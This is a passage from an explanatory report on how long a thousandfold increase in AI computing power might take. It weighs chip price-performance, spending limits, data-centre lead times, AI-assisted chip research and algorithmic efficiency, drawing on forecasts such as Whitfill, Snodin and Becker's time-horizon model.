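- **Spending stays flat, but chips keep improving.** With price-performance rising 1.35× a year, it takes about 23 years. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025, it would take about 17.

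The next table adds some combinations, with spending and the number of chips growing at the same rate. This is a simplification because the price of a chip also changes.

| Growth in spending | Chips improve 1.35× a year | Half as fast (1.16×) | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85× a year | 7.5 years | 9 years | 11 years |
| 1.1× a year | 17 years | 28 years | 72 years |
| None | 23 years | 46 years | Never |

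Halving the rate of chip progress costs a year and a half if spending keeps surging, but 23 years if spending is flat.

The growth in the top row can't last. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, and a thousandfold increase in computing power in 7.5 years would require spending to rise about 100-fold, to roughly the output of the entire world economy. If spending instead grows at its current pace, reaches $5 trillion a year in about 2.6 years and then levels off, computing power will have grown 11-fold by that point. The remaining 91-fold increase would have to come from better chips and would take another 15 years. If chips improved half as fast, the thousandfold increase would take about 35 years instead of 18, and nearly all the delay would come after spending stopped growing.

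Lower prices and longer chip lifetimes could partly offset the slowdown. Nvidia's margin on the B200 is about 80%, so if competition forced it to sell at cost, the same money would buy about five times as many chips. That equals more than five years of progress at 1.35× a year, but it can happen only once, and the gain is smaller for a whole data centre. Owners would also keep their chips longer if new ones were hardly better. If purchases stayed constant, using each chip for six years instead of three would double the number in use.

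Electricity would make the flat-spending case harder. The central estimate of the limit on chips' energy efficiency is only about 54 times the 2026 level, so even at that limit, 1,000 times as much computing would need nearly 20 times as much power.

Forecasts also depend on what is measured. If the capacity to run AI agents kept growing at the rate in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it would rise a thousandfold in only 4.5 years, though one year is a short record to extrapolate from.

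### How long can spending keep surging?

Epoch AI judged in 2024 that AI training could keep growing at its usual pace until about 2030. Europe 2031 has since checked whether there will be enough lithography machines for its own forecast. Based on an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, it assumes that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. In theory, they could print enough chips from 2026 onwards to use 780–870 gigawatts. If half of that capacity went to AI, the AI chips would use 390–430 gigawatts, somewhat more than the forecast needs. The margin is small, so supply could fall short if chipmakers use more than half of their machines for phones, computers and other products, or if there is too little memory or packaging.

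In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in AI compute would slow because bigger projects take longer. Investors don't know what returns to expect, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will probably pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and see how much money it makes before deciding on the next, and each round takes longer than the last.

| Investment by one AI company | What it requires | Time from plan to use |
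|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2× a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

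The argument has two weak points. Companies can start one project before they know how the last one turned out, and they can build faster. xAI, for example, completed the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be about half as large as its best guess.

OpenAI's plans don't show much of a slowdown yet. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5× a year, compared with 3× a year from 2023 to 2025. But these are only plans, and OpenAI is one of the fastest-growing buyers and had not yet reached the scale at which the longest lead times apply.

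A simpler reason to expect a slowdown is that buyers have limited budgets. Companies can increase their spending quickly when it is a small part of their income, but in 2026 the largest buyers were already investing close to all the cash they generated. If AI revenue doesn't grow fast enough to pay for the next round, spending will level off however many chips the factories can make. Growth in compute would then fall towards the rate at which price-performance improves, so weaker chip progress would have its largest effect at that point.

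### Could AI speed up chip research?

AI might make chips improve faster. The chip industry has had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep up the pace, and AI systems could do the work of far more researchers than companies can hire. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress, a successor to Cotra's, divides software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes that AI gradually takes them over. Astral Codex Ten reports that adding this feedback moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

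If AI raised chip progress from 1.35× to 2× a year, the gain would again be largest after spending levels off. With flat spending, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 10 years instead of 23. With spending growing at its current pace, it would take about 5 years instead of 7.5.

Chip design is likely to benefit first, because companies can make better-designed chips in existing factories. Dean expected AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, and took OpenAI's hiring of Google's chip designers as an early sign. But he forecast only a small gain, partly because he expected AI companies to direct most of their automated research at other problems. He predicted that the average AI chip of 2027 would have 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area, compared with 2.2 times on the old trend.

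Manufacturing is harder to speed up. A new transistor has to go through many rounds of test wafers, and a new factory takes four or five years to build. imec expects at least ten years between TSMC's first demonstration of stacked transistors and commercial chips that use them. AI could shorten the time engineers spend deciding what to try next, but they would still have to wait for each round of test wafers to be made.

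The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, leaves automated hardware research out of its newer *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group says hardware research has longer lead times than software research, but thinks even a year might be enough for automating it to make a substantial difference. Partly for this reason, one of its forecasters raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%. This is a judgement about very capable future systems, so it provides little evidence about chip progress before they exist.

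### How much can better algorithms make up?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters account for this by multiplying actual compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute".

Cotra's biggest forecasting error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match an older model had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Cotra lowered that rate to about 1.3×, expecting slower progress on harder, less well-defined problems. Using later data from Epoch AI, Astral Codex Ten puts the actual rate at 3×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6×. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

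If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in 6.3 years even with no new chips. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this dependence. They assumed that algorithms improve through experiments, that experiments need compute, and that new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, this gives

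growth in algorithms = (λ / β) × growth in compute for experiments

where λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute growth halves, so does the growth rate of algorithms.

The next table compares the two assumptions. The last column shows the results if algorithmic progress of 3× a year depends on compute growth of 2.5× a year.

| | 1,000× compute | 1,000× effective compute, algorithms unaffected | 1,000× effective compute, algorithms slow too |
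|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth | 7.5 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| Same growth in chip numbers, no better chips | 11 years | 4.0 years | 5.1 years |
| Flat spending, chips improve 1.35× a year | 23 years | 4.9 years | 10.5 years |
| Flat spending, no better chips | Never | 6.3 years | Never |

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a person would take to do software tasks that the system completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, they forecast a seven-year delay. More demanding milestones are further away, so more of the progress towards them falls in the slow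 period.

This forecast assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. Slower chip progress would therefore lengthen the delays.

The evidence for the model is limited. The model implies that time horizon should rise with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for different algorithms. The study tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. A single slope fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Llama's developers used the same training data for every size.

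The more doubtful assumption is that only compute limits research on algorithms. If researchers' time also matters, AI systems that do research could keep algorithms improving after chips and spending have slowed. In most simulations by the AI Futures Project, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards human-level AI. But in the same model, AI companies run short of compute for experiments once coding is automated, so a hardware slowdown would still hold back algorithms to some extent.
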